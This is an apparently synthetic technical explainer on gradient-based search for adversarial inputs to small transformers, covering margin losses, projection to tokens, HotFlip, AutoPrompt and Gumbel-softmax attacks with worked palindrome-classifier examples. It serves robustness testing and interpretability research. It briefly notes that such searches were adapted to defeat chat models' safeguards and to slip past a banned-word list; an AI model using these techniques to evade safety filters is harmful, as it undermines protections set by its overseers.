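# Gradient-based search for adversarial inputs to small transformer circuits

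## Small transformers, circuits and adversarial inputs

Gradient-based search for adversarial inputs finds inputs that make a neural network fail. The search starts from an ordinary example and follows the gradient of the model's error, the direction in which the error grows fastest, changing chosen parts of the example until the model answers wrongly. Researchers apply it to small transformers (the transformer is the network design behind current language models), both to find mistakes that random testing misses and to learn which internal components produce them. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) describe such a procedure in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They suggest using it, for example, to look for strings that a classifier wrongly accepts as palindromes.

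*Capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges*, by Acelas, describes one such classifier, which read sequences of twenty symbols and misclassified certain sets of them. A failure could look like the string 2 7 4 1 1 4 9 2, an invented example shortened to eight digits. It is not a palindrome because the second digit is 7 and the seventh is 9, although the other three mirrored pairs match. If a classifier accepts it as a palindrome, anyone can confirm the error by reading the string backwards.

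Random testing would hardly ever find a case like this. Among random strings of twenty digits, only about nine in a billion have exactly one mismatched pair. A tester can build near-palindromes on purpose, but only after guessing that the model fails on them, and it may fail only for particular digits in particular positions. Acelas built another puzzle around a similar difficulty, in which a four-layer transformer performs a single copying task on more than 99.999% of its possible inputs and departs from it on five hidden patterns, each covering around 10,000 sequences. The gradient offers some guidance to a tester with no such guess. Since digits are discrete, the search optimises the vectors that represent them and then converts the result back into digits.

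### One string through a small transformer

Acelas's palindrome classifier has two layers with two attention heads each. Its input has 22 positions: a START marker, the twenty symbols and an END marker. Each position holds one token, a discrete unit of input that in a language model is typically a word or part of a word. The shortened string above therefore takes ten positions.

The model first looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Both 4s in the string have the same embedding, so the model adds a second vector that depends only on position to distinguish them. For N tokens and vectors of d numbers each, the result is an N × d array, x₀. This array is the starting value of the residual stream, which holds one vector per position. Every later component adds its output to these vectors.

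An attention head moves information from some positions to others. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe each head by two matrices. The first (the QK matrix) determines how strongly each position draws on each of the others, which is the head's attention pattern. The second (the OV matrix) determines what the head writes into the residual stream once it has drawn on them. With two heads in the first layer, the update is

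x₁ = x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀).

Both first-layer heads take x₀ as input, so neither can use the other's output. The second-layer heads take x₁, which includes both outputs, so the model can compute in two steps. In the palindrome case, a first-layer head might carry information about the 7 in the second place to its mirror position, which holds the 9, and a second-layer head might then carry the evidence of a mismatch to the END marker. Finding out whether a given trained model divides the work this way requires testing it.

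At END, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each possible answer. Suppose the string above, which is not a palindrome, yields a logit of 3.0 for "palindrome" and 1.2 for "not a palindrome". The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, here 1.2 − 3.0 = −1.8. A negative difference means the model is wrong. A string with a difference of +0.1 still counts as correct when measuring accuracy, but it is close to failure, and a search can use that information before any error has occurred.

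Much of this research has focused on GPT-2 Small, a larger language model with the same basic design. It has 117 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Each attention layer is followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors as they pass through the model.

### Circuits and the tools for locating them

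A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. Wang and colleagues describe it as a subgraph of the model, with components such as attention heads as nodes and the interactions between them as edges. In their example, GPT-2 Small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit they propose contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

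Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the circuit still performs the task. Wang and colleagues call this property faithfulness. They add two criteria, completeness (the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains nothing irrelevant). They report that their circuit fails the hardest of these tests.

Activation patching is the usual way to test whether a component matters. It replaces the component's output with its output on another input and measures the causal effect. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps: overwriting the activation, running the model forward, and comparing the new output with the original on a chosen metric.

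In an example of activation patching, a researcher runs GPT-2 Small on the sentence about Mary and John and notes the logit difference between the two names. The researcher then runs it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, stores one head's output, and inserts it into a second run on the original sentence. A sharp fall in the logit difference means the head was supplying information the model needs. Wang and colleagues used a refined version that follows only selected routes out of a head, and found three late heads whose replacement caused a large drop in the logit difference.

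The result of an ablation depends on what the researcher substitutes for the head's original output. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant. Substituting that average preserves the constant, but the average may be a vector that the model never produces on any real input. Resample ablation avoids both problems by using the head's output on a randomly drawn input from the same task.

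**Example of resample ablation.** While the classifier processes 2 7 4 1 1 4 9 2, the researcher replaces one head's output with the same head's output on a random string from the dataset, such as 5 0 3 8 8 3 0 5. The model produces the inserted vector in normal operation, so if the answer changes, the cause is probably the different information in the vector and not that the vector is unusual for the model.

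García-Carrasco and colleagues prefer resample ablation for this reason, but it is not always the better choice. Conmy and colleagues tested their automated circuit search on two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. The search recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but performed poorly when it replaced them with activations from other inputs. Patching can also understate a component's role. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that copy the correct name only after the researcher has disabled the heads that normally do so.

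Logit attribution calculates each component's contribution to the logits without intervening on the model. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs and the unembedding is linear, so the logits are a sum of contributions from each component. For a head with output h, the direct contribution to the logit of answer k is the dot product W_U[k] · h. Layer normalisation complicates this calculation because it is not linear, but García-Carrasco and colleagues treat it as approximately linear.

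As an example of logit attribution, suppose the classifier's four heads contribute +0.2, −0.4, +0.9 and −2.5 to the logit difference on the misclassified string, and the embeddings contribute nothing. These contributions sum to the −1.8 given above, and the fourth head accounts for most of the error.

An investigation would begin with the fourth head, though the fault may lie elsewhere. Attribution measures only direct contributions, so the head may be accurately passing on an error from a first-layer head. A negative contribution is also not necessarily abnormal. Wang and colleagues identified two heads in GPT-2 Small that routinely write against the correct name, even on sentences that the model completes correctly. They speculate that this helps the model to hedge. It is therefore prudent to compare a head's contribution on failing inputs with its contribution on similar inputs that the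 model gets right.

### Two definitions of an adversarial input

The term "adversarial example" comes from research on image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, and Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015, drew attention to images that a network misclassifies after a change too small for a person to notice. García-Carrasco and colleagues give the usual definition. For a model f and an input x that f correctly classifies as y, an adversarial sample is an input x′ within a small distance ε of x, by some measure of similarity, that f does not classify as y.

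The distance limit is meant to keep the original label correct after the input changes. Nobody has a formula for deciding whether an image shows a cat, but if x shows a cat and x′ looks identical, x′ shows a cat too. This reasoning is already less reliable for ordinary text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so someone has to judge whether the original label still applies.

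Rule-based tasks need no such protection. Let R(x) be the answer that the rule gives for x, for instance whether x is a palindrome. An input is then adversarial whenever f(x) differs from R(x). This definition doesn't depend on a starting example or the distance from one, so an error counts even if the search has changed every digit. The only restriction is that the rule must apply to x, so a string that has the wrong length or lacks its END marker cannot count as a failure.

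The distance-based definition from image research gives wrong results for palindromes. Changing the seventh digit of the palindrome 2 7 4 1 1 4 7 2 to 9 alters only one token, but the sequence is no longer a palindrome. Under that definition, a classifier that correctly switches to "not a palindrome" would count as fooled, while one that wrongly keeps answering "palindrome" would count as robust. García-Carrasco and colleagues state this definition, but their suggestion about palindromes makes sense only under the rule-based one, and their algorithm sets no limit on distance. It searches only over free positions, which the user allows to change, and uses a binary mask to fix the others. In what follows, an adversarial input is one chosen or optimised so that the model gets it wrong although the correct answer is clear.

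Under either definition, a successful search shows that one bad input exists but cannot rule out a worse one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes this point about attacks on interpretability tools, and it also applies to the palindrome classifier. Finding one non-palindrome that the model accepts proves only that the model is imperfect. If a search finds nothing, there may be no failures, or the search may have been too weak to find them.

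### One-task models and circuits in language models

Researchers use small models for this kind of work because a person can examine every part of them. GPT-2 Small's weights are also public, but nobody can read through 117 million numbers, whereas a model with four heads has few components to search for a mechanism. Researchers still study such models. In Bau Lab's public puzzle *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), participants try to work out the algorithm learned by a two-layer transformer with 9,600 parameters that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten.

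Small transformers also allow exact answers. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* examines a one-layer transformer with only 113 × 113 (12,769) possible inputs. The model labels 98.6% of them correctly, and a computer can list all of the roughly 180 errors. According to the post, despite this accuracy, the network never learned the labelling function behind its training data. High accuracy on a task is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the intended rule.

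Explanations of small models can also be tested unusually strictly. Acelas set all the weights of one first-layer head in the palindrome classifier to zero and asked participants to fill in the missing weights by hand, without gradient descent. Someone who has misunderstood the mechanism is unlikely to succeed. According to Acelas, reverse engineering suggests that the right weights for this head alone would give the model perfect accuracy, which the original never had.

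In a model trained on one task, the task and the training data coincide, so an explanation can aim to cover the whole network. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues noted that researchers had reverse-engineered some small models on all inputs in their training distribution. They considered this intractable for general language models, so circuit research on those models focused on one task at a time. The researcher defines the task with a dataset of prompts, and the circuit is a claim about those prompts. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 Small preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. It preferred the repeated name in about 700 examples, and these aggregate figures don't show what those examples had in common.

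Errors are also harder to interpret in a language model. GPT-2 Small learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, not specifically to name the recipient of a drink. Even on the sentences Wang and colleagues used, it assigned the correct name an average probability of only 49%, and some of the other continuations may be perfectly good English. A mistake may also originate in a component outside the proposed circuit that responds to some incidental feature of the sentence. In the palindrome classifier, every component belongs to a network trained for the task, and any well-formed string has a correct answer. For GPT-2 Small, a search that can rewrite the whole prompt can easily produce text to which the researcher's rule no longer applies, so there is good reason to keep the sentence template fixed and vary only the names.

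## The basic search: objective, free positions and projection to tokens

A search for failing inputs needs a number that falls as the model comes closer to a mistake. García-Carrasco and colleagues use the margin loss. For an input x with correct answer y, where f(x)_k is the model's logit for answer k, the loss is

L(x, y) = max( f(x)_y − max_{k≠y} f(x)_k + κ, 0 ).

The first two terms form the logit difference. The search changes x to reduce L, which lowers the correct answer's logit relative to its closest competitor's. The constant κ (kappa) sets how far ahead the wrong answer must be for the search to count as finished. The outer maximum keeps the loss from falling below zero, so the search does not keep enlarging an error that is already large enough.

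**Example of the margin loss.** With κ = 1, a string that the palindrome classifier gets right with a logit difference of +0.1 has a loss of 1.1. If the search lowers the difference to −0.4, the model gives the wrong answer, but the loss is still 0.6, so the search continues. The string 2 7 4 1 1 4 9 2, with its difference of −1.8, has a loss of max(−0.8, 0) = 0.

According to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library of attacks and defences, this loss is zero exactly when some wrong answer's logit exceeds the correct answer's by at least κ. If κ is 0, the loss is already zero at a tie, so the search can stop before the model makes an error. A small positive κ prevents this.

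The loss depends on which wrong answers the inner maximum includes. García-Carrasco and colleagues define their logit difference over a set of possible answers, such as the capital letters, but their formula for the margin loss doesn't restrict the answers. GPT-2 Small assigns a logit to each of about 50,000 tokens. If every token except the correct one counts as a wrong answer, the loss can reach zero because a bracket or a lower-case letter has a higher logit than the correct capital, even though that token may be a reasonable continuation of the text. Using the same answer set for the loss and the logit difference is safer.

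García-Carrasco and colleagues credit the margin loss to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which they also cite for the link between a language model's size and its performance. This is probably a citation error. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) use the same loss in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* and cite earlier attacks on image classifiers by Carlini and Wagner.

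In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for such attacks. An objective based on the margin between logits worked best, and cross-entropy, the usual training loss, worked worst, although earlier work had recommended it most often. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, and it hardly changes while the model is confident in that answer. With two possible answers and a logit difference of 10, that probability is about 0.99995. Lowering the logit difference slightly changes the margin loss by the same amount, but changes the cross-entropy by only about 0.00005 times that amount.

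Part of the advantage that Carlini and Wagner measured came from balancing the objective against a penalty for large changes to the image, which the search by García-Carrasco and colleagues doesn't have. But the problem of vanishing gradients remains. Carlini and Wagner also attacked networks whose training had made the logits roughly a hundred times larger. The gradient of the cross-entropy on these networks was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, and an older attack failed until Carlini and Wagner gave it a logit-based objective. A small transformer that is almost perfect on its task may well be confident enough to cause a similar problem.

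### Free positions and candidate tokens

Gradients are useful only when the input can change gradually, and tokens are discrete. As Guo and colleagues point out, this is why attacks designed for images do not carry over directly to text. The input cannot move gradually from the token 3 to the token 9, but the embeddings of these tokens are vectors in a continuous space, and every later computation in the model is differentiable. The search therefore calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at each position, and two settings determine how it can use that gradient.

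The first setting is the mask, m, which is 1 at each free position and 0 elsewhere. The search multiplies the gradient at each position by the mask's value there, so where the value is 0, the vector never moves and the original token stays in place. The mask also covers START and END, so to free only the seventh digit of an eight-digit string, the user sets it to 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0.

Choosing a mask means guessing where the weakness lies. García-Carrasco and colleagues expect the user to run the search repeatedly, refining both the starting examples and the choice of free positions. Carlini and Wagner automated a similar choice for images. Their procedure runs an attack with every pixel free, fixes the pixel whose change contributed least, and repeats until the attack fails. Applied to strings, the same approach would begin with all the digits free and end with a small set of positions that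 is enough to cause an error, though not necessarily the smallest such set.

The second setting is the candidate vocabulary, the set of tokens that the search may place at a free position. In the published algorithm, projection selects from the whole embedding table. For the palindrome classifier, this table includes START and END, and a string with END in the middle has no correct answer under the rule. To avoid this, the user can give each free position i its own candidate set C_i. Projection then replaces a vector p at position i with the nearest embedding e(v) for v in C_i, where distance is ‖p − e(v)‖.

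Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, tried a restriction of this kind while searching for short text prompts from which an image generator would recreate a given picture. In one experiment they projected only onto tokens from a prepared bank of keywords. The similarity score between the original and generated pictures rose on all four datasets, by between 0.005 and 0.029. So a smaller vocabulary doesn't necessarily make the search worse, at least when it is chosen to suit the task. They also excluded certain tokens to show that the search could get around an image service's list of banned words. Excluding a token is also the simplest way to keep the correct answer from changing in the palindrome search described below.

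### Algorithm 1, line by line

The procedure that García-Carrasco and colleagues publish as Algorithm 1 takes the model, the loss, the embedding table E, a dataset, a number of steps, a learning rate α and the mask m. The learning rate scales the size of each step. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a starting example A from the dataset.
2. Embed it: P ← Embed(A). This gives one d-dimensional vector for each of the N tokens. P is the continuous copy, which the search will move.
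3. Project: P′ ← Proj_E(P). Each vector in P′ is the real token embedding nearest to the corresponding vector in P.
4. Run the model on P′ and take the gradient of the loss there: G = ∇_{P′} L(P′, y, f).
5. Update the continuous copy at the free positions: P ← P − α m G.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the chosen number of steps.
7. Project P once more, convert the result to tokens and return them.

P contains only token embeddings. The model adds its position vectors afterwards, as it does for any input. If P included position vectors, step 3 would compare a sum of two vectors with a table of token embeddings, and the nearest match would mean little.

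Steps 4 and 5 use different arrays. The search calculates the gradient at P′, which corresponds to a real string, and applies it to P, which usually doesn't. García-Carrasco and colleagues took this technique from Wen and colleagues, who call their version PEZ and used it to find prompts that improve a model's performance. The adversarial version adds the mask and replaces PEZ's objective with one that rewards errors. Wen and colleagues built on earlier methods that already projected vectors onto real tokens, adding the separate continuous copy, an idea from research on training networks whose weights can take only a few values.

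The algorithm ignores the projection when it calculates G, so G is not the exact gradient of the loss with respect to P. The exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a small movement of P usually leaves the nearest token unchanged, and with it the projected string and its loss. The algorithm uses G as a heuristic for which way to move P, and the loss is not guaranteed to fall when P′ eventually changes to another token.

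Using P′ is helpful in practice because every pass through the loop tests a real string. If the model fails on that string by the required margin, the loss and gradient are both zero, so the plain update in step 5 leaves P unchanged and later passes return the same string. Optimisers with momentum carry over part of the previous steps and may keep moving P after a success, so when using one it is safer to save each failing string as it appears.

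The published algorithm does its last projection after its last calculation of the loss, so it can return a string on which it has never run the model. It also doesn't check whether the model gets that string wrong. The user should run the finished string through the unmodified model and compare the answer with the correct one. A run may fail only because the search has settled in a region where no small step helps. Carlini and Wagner dealt with this by starting from several random points near the original image. A palindrome search can start from several different strings, which also helps if the model fails only on particular digits.

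### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with two-dimensional embeddings, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (−1, 0). The search starts with a at one free position. The gradient there is (0.5, −1) and the learning rate is 0.3. Each update subtracts 0.3 × (0.5, −1) = (0.15, −0.3), so the first coordinate falls by 0.15 and the second rises by 0.3.

| Updates made | Continuous copy | Distance to a | Distance to b | Distance to c | Nearest token |
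|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.41 | 2 | a |
| 1 | (0.85, 0.3) | 0.34 | 1.10 | 1.87 | a |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.80 | a |
| 3 | (0.55, 0.9) | 1.01 | 0.56 | 1.79 | b |

After the first and second updates, the nearest token is still a, so the model receives the same input and the gradient is again (0.5, −1). The updates to the copy accumulate, however, and after the third it is closer to b. On the next pass, the search runs the model with b in place and uses the gradient at b. This pass is the first test of whether b causes an error, because the gradient at a gave only a local estimate.

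Now suppose that the search keeps no continuous copy and projects after every update. Wen and colleagues give the formula for one such method, which they call AutoPrompt-SGD:

P_{i+1} = Proj_E[ P_i − η ∇L(P_i) ],

where η is the learning rate. The first update again leads to (0.85, 0.3), but the projection returns the vector to (1, 0). The second update begins at (1, 0), uses the same gradient and ends in the same place. However many steps the search takes, it never leaves a.

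A larger learning rate would solve the problem in this example. One step from a leads to (1 − 0.5η, η), which is nearer to b than to a when η exceeds 2/3. At η = 0.7, the vector reaches (0.65, 0.7) and projects to b. In a real model, the threshold depends on the size of the gradient and the distances between embeddings, which both vary from token to token. Wen and colleagues report that methods which project after every step can stall this way and may need extensive tuning. They ran those methods with learning rates of 1, 3 and 10, and their own method with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

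The measured benefit of the continuous copy varies by task. In classifying news articles by topic, prompts that Wen and colleagues found with it reached about 77% accuracy, compared with about 74% for AutoPrompt-SGD. On one of their sentiment tasks, both methods reached about 88%. These experiments looked for prompts that help a model, so they are only indirect evidence about searches for errors.

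Another option is to optimise the vectors freely and project once at the end. Carlini and Wagner did something similar with images, where pixel intensities must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. They ignored this restriction during the search and rounded afterwards, which made the result only slightly worse. Projection could do more damage than rounding, because neighbouring token embeddings may be much further apart than neighbouring intensities. In the three-token example, a free search might reach zero loss at (0.7, 0.6), but projection would then return a, the token on which the model was right to begin with.

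*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) also warns that an attack that succeeds at a continuous point may fail with the corresponding real tokens. Its attack therefore adds a second loss term, calculated on actual tokens. On the news task, Wen and colleagues reached about 93% accuracy with vectors that did not have to match any token, 16 percentage points more than with their best real tokens. Much of the gain from an unrestricted search may therefore come from points that don't correspond to any string.

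### When changing a token changes the correct answer

Algorithm 1 passes the correct answer y to the loss but never recalculates it. This is safe only if every string the search can reach has the same correct answer as the starting example. For palindromes, changing a single digit can change the correct answer.

The user can avoid the problem by choosing suitable free positions and candidates. The first half of a palindrome determines every digit in the second half. To find non-palindromes that the model accepts, the user can fix the first half of the string, free one position in the second half and exclude the digit that a palindrome would have there.

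**Example of the palindrome search.** The starting string is 2 7 4 1 1 4 3 2, and only the seventh digit is free. The string becomes a palindrome if that digit is 7, so the candidates are the other nine digits, with START and END excluded as well. Whichever candidate the search selects, the correct answer remains "not a palindrome". The loss is then

L = max( logit("not a palindrome") − logit("palindrome") + κ, 0 ).

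If the search arrives at 9 and the loss there is zero, the model has accepted a string that is not a palindrome.

This small case needs no gradient, because the user could try all nine digits. Gradient search becomes worthwhile when more positions are free. If the whole second half of a twenty-digit string may change, there are ten billion possible completions, and only one is a palindrome.

Now suppose the user forgets to exclude the 7. On the starting string, the model gives "not a palindrome" a logit of 2.5 and "palindrome" a logit of −0.5. The logit difference is 3.0 and, with κ = 1, the loss is 4.0. The search changes the free digit to 7, which produces the palindrome 2 7 4 1 1 4 7 2. The model now gives "palindrome" 3.5 and "not a palindrome" −1.5. The formula still treats "not a palindrome" as the correct answer, so the difference is −1.5 − 3.5 = −5.0 and the loss is zero. The algorithm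 therefore returns the string as an adversarial input, even though the model has classified it correctly. If the formula used the new correct answer, the difference would be +5.0 and the loss 6.0.

A better classifier is, if anything, more prone to this false result. It responds strongly to the completing digit, so that digit is likely to reduce the outdated loss the most. Once the search selects that digit, the gradient is zero and the search stops, so it may never reach the 9 on which the model actually fails.

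The mistake can also spoil a later logit attribution. If the recorded answer for 2 7 4 1 1 4 7 2 is still "not a palindrome", the heads that recognise the palindrome will have large negative contributions, and the investigator would look for a fault in them even though they worked.

With two or more free positions, excluding the completing digit at each of them is stricter than necessary. If the seventh and eighth digits are both free, this rule excludes 7 as the seventh digit and 2 as the eighth. That keeps the correct answer constant, but it also rules out 2 7 4 1 1 4 9 2, where only the seventh digit is wrong. A classifier may plausibly fail on strings with a single mismatch, so a search that cannot reach them may miss the most interesting errors. It is better to allow both digits and reject only the combination that completes the palindrome.

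The user can also recalculate the correct answer after every projection by applying the rule to the string that P′ represents. When the search reaches a palindrome, y changes to "palindrome" and the loss becomes large again if the model is right, which prevents the false success. However, the search may then move back and forth between the palindrome and its neighbours, because changes that make the model favour "palindrome" lower the loss at a non-palindrome but raise it at the palindrome. For a single free position, excluding one digit is simpler.

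To find the opposite error, a palindrome that the model rejects, the search has to change mirrored digits together, because changing one digit breaks a palindrome unless it is the middle digit of an odd-length string. One way is to keep a single continuous vector for both positions, add their two gradients and project to one shared token. Every string that the search visits is then a palindrome, so y never changes.

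Language tasks can have the same problem. In an acronym task, replacing "Officer" with "Manager" in "Chief Executive Officer" changes the correct last letter from O to M, so the user must either recalculate the letter or limit the candidates to words beginning with O. For sentiment or topic classification, no rule gives the correct label after a change. Guo and colleagues add terms to their loss that favour fluent text with a meaning close to the original, then check only that the model misclassifies the result. A high similarity score makes it more likely that the original label still applies, but someone still has to read the sentence before counting the result as an error.

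## Other gradient methods, and where gradients mislead

Algorithm 1 changes a token only when the moving vector comes closer to another embedding. A search can also directly estimate how much each possible token replacement would change the loss, then make the most promising swap. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced such an estimate for attacks on text classifiers.

### Scoring every swap from one gradient

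Let e(a) be the embedding of the token now at some position, and let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to that embedding. Replacing a with b moves the input at that position by δ = e(b) − e(a). If the loss changes at a constant rate along the way, then

L(e(b)) ≈ L(e(a)) + δ · g,

and the predicted change in the loss is

s(a → b) = (e(b) − e(a)) · g.

In the three-token example of the previous section, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, 0) and the gradient at a is (0.5, −1). Swapping a for b moves the input by (−1, 1), so the predicted change is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. Swapping a for c moves it by (−2, 0), which gives −1.0. By this score, b is the better swap, and finding it requires no learning rate or intermediate steps.

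Ebrahimi and colleagues write the score in terms of one-hot vectors, which are all zeros except for a 1 marking the chosen token. Their version is the derivative of the loss with respect to the new token's entry minus the derivative with respect to the old token's entry. The embedding is a linear function of the one-hot vector, so the two versions give the same number. Because their loss rises as the model gets worse, they look for the largest increase, whereas the margin loss falls and the search picks the most negative score.

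The main advantage is that this takes less computation. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position, and multiplying those gradients by the embedding table scores every possible swap. A string of twenty free digits has 180 possible single swaps, and calculating each loss exactly would take 180 forward passes.

To change several tokens, Ebrahimi and colleagues make one swap, recalculate the gradient on the changed text, and add the new score to the old one. They use a beam search, which keeps the b best partial solutions at each step. For r swaps, this takes on the order of b × r forward and backward passes. Evaluating every possible swap exactly would multiply that number by the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary.

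They tried the method on a classifier that reads news articles character by character. Using a beam of ten and changing up to 10% of the characters, the search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even counting only errors made with at least 0.9 confidence. On a sentiment classifier that reads whole words, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. They attribute the low number to the restrictions they imposed to preserve meaning, which a palindrome search does not need. A replacement word had to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and very common words could not be replaced.

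### Checking a shortlist exactly

The score is only an estimate, so *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses it only to make a shortlist. The method searches for a few extra tokens that, when added to a text, draw out what a language model has learned, for instance about the text's sentiment. At each step it considers one of these extra tokens, calculates e(w) · g for every token w in the vocabulary, and keeps the k best, with k between 10 and 100. It then runs the model on each of the k candidates and continues with the one that performs best.

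Their formula leaves out e(a) · g, which is the same for every candidate at a given position and so cannot affect the ranking there. A search that compares swaps at different positions has to include it.

**Example of a shortlist.** Suppose the loss at a is 2.0. The scores predict a loss of 0.5 after a swap to b and 1.0 after a swap to c, but forward passes give actual losses of 2.5 for b and 1.0 for c. A search that relies on the scores alone moves to b and raises the loss. A search that shortlists both swaps and checks them with forward passes moves to c.

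With the words Shin and colleagues found, the language model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film-review sentences correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt they had written by hand. The best set of words was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The objective did not reward ordinary English, and a search for errors in a language model can produce equally odd text unless the user limits the candidates. Later searches designed to defeat chat models' safeguards combine gradient shortlists and exact checks in much the same way.

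The AutoPrompt-SGD method that Wen and colleagues tested shares the name but uses neither a shortlist nor an exact comparison of candidates.

### Optimising token probabilities

Guo and colleagues put off the choice of tokens until the optimisation has finished. They optimise a matrix Θ with one row for each position and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns row i into a list of probabilities, πᵢ, and the model receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities:

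e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ e(j).

In the three-token example, probabilities of 0.7 for a and 0.3 for b give the input (0.7, 0.3). This average changes smoothly with Θ, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust it.

An average may behave unlike any of the tokens in it. Equal parts of a and c give (0, 0), which is not the embedding of any token, and the model might fail there but answer correctly on both a and c. To keep the inputs closer to real tokens, Guo and colleagues add random noise before the softmax:

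π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + uᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + uᵢᵥ)/T).

Each uᵢⱼ is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and T is a temperature. When T is very low, almost every sample puts nearly all its weight on a single token, which is token j with probability πᵢⱼ. The search then approximately minimises the average loss over random real strings. A higher temperature gives smoother gradients but allows more mixing between tokens. This technique is called Gumbel-softmax sampling.

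The full objective has three parts:

average margin loss + λ_lm × (lack of fluency) + λ_sim × (change in meaning).

A separate language model measures fluency by the probability it assigns to the text. To compare meaning, Guo and colleagues use BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with the token of the new text that has the most similar contextual embedding. The two λ values weight these terms. Both terms are differentiable, so the gradient includes them along with the margin loss.

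Each search starts close to the original text. Guo and colleagues set the entry in Θ for each original token to 12 or 15 and all others to zero. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this gives the original token an initial probability of about 76% or 98%. After 100 optimisation steps, they draw up to 100 real texts from the resulting distribution and stop at the first one that the model misclassifies. They test the draws because a low average loss does not guarantee that the model will misclassify every one.

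The attack's results were strong for 2021. It reduced a GPT-2 classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 6.6% on a set of news articles, and from 97.8% to 2.9% on restaurant and business reviews. On the news articles, it reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for BERT-Attack, an earlier method that used no gradients. Each example took about 20 seconds. Texts sampled from the distribution optimised on GPT-2 also fooled other models, reducing the BERT classifier's accuracy on the same articles to 8.8%.

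These figures include every misclassification, whether or not the original label still applied. In one published success, the second of two sentences about pesticide limits said there was "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration in water, which contradicted the first. The attack replaced "no" with "varying", and the model changed its answer from "contradiction" to "entailment", as a careful reader might well do too.

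For the palindrome classifier, the method doesn't need the terms for fluency and meaning, and Θ needs rows only for the free positions and columns only for the permitted digits. The loss still needs the precautions from Algorithm 1 against using an outdated correct answer.

### Large jumps between embeddings

The swap score is reliable for small movements, but a swap takes the input all the way from one embedding to another. A second-order expansion shows what the score omits:

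L(e(b)) − L(e(a)) = δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at a. The middle term measures how much the slope changes along the way, and it grows with the square of the distance.

The losses in the shortlist example fit this formula if the loss has a second derivative of 4 in the second coordinate and no other curvature. The swap to b moves one unit in that coordinate, which adds ½ × 4 × 1² = 2 to the predicted change of −1.5. The real change is therefore +0.5, and the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.5. The swap to c doesn't change the second coordinate, so its score of −1.0 is exact, even though c is further from a than b is.

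Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use this expansion to study attribution patching, a fast estimate of activation patching that replaces many separate interventions with a single gradient calculation. In their case δ is the difference between two activations inside the model, not between two token embeddings. They propose a reliability score,

|δᵀHδ| / (2 |δ · g|),

which compares the curvature term with the first-order estimate. A value near 1 means that curvature could change the size or even the sign of the estimate. In the example the swap to b has a value of 1.33 and the swap to c has a value of 0, so the score would have flagged the right one.

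This correction is less attractive in an input search because it requires a forward pass and two backward passes, while a single forward pass gives the exact loss for a candidate token. But a user might calculate the reliability score for a sample of swaps to learn whether a particular model's gradients are worth following.

Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change. Across three model families, curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. When a search swaps an input token, the whole network is downstream of the change, so there is little reason to expect the first-order estimate to be more accurate, although their experiments did not test this case.

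The margin loss causes a smaller problem. It cannot fall below zero, so a swap with a score of −1.5 cannot lower a loss of 1.0 by the predicted 1.5. The score then indicates only that the swap may be enough to bring the loss to zero. Ranking swaps by their predicted effect on the logit difference avoids this.

### Saturated attention and flat regions

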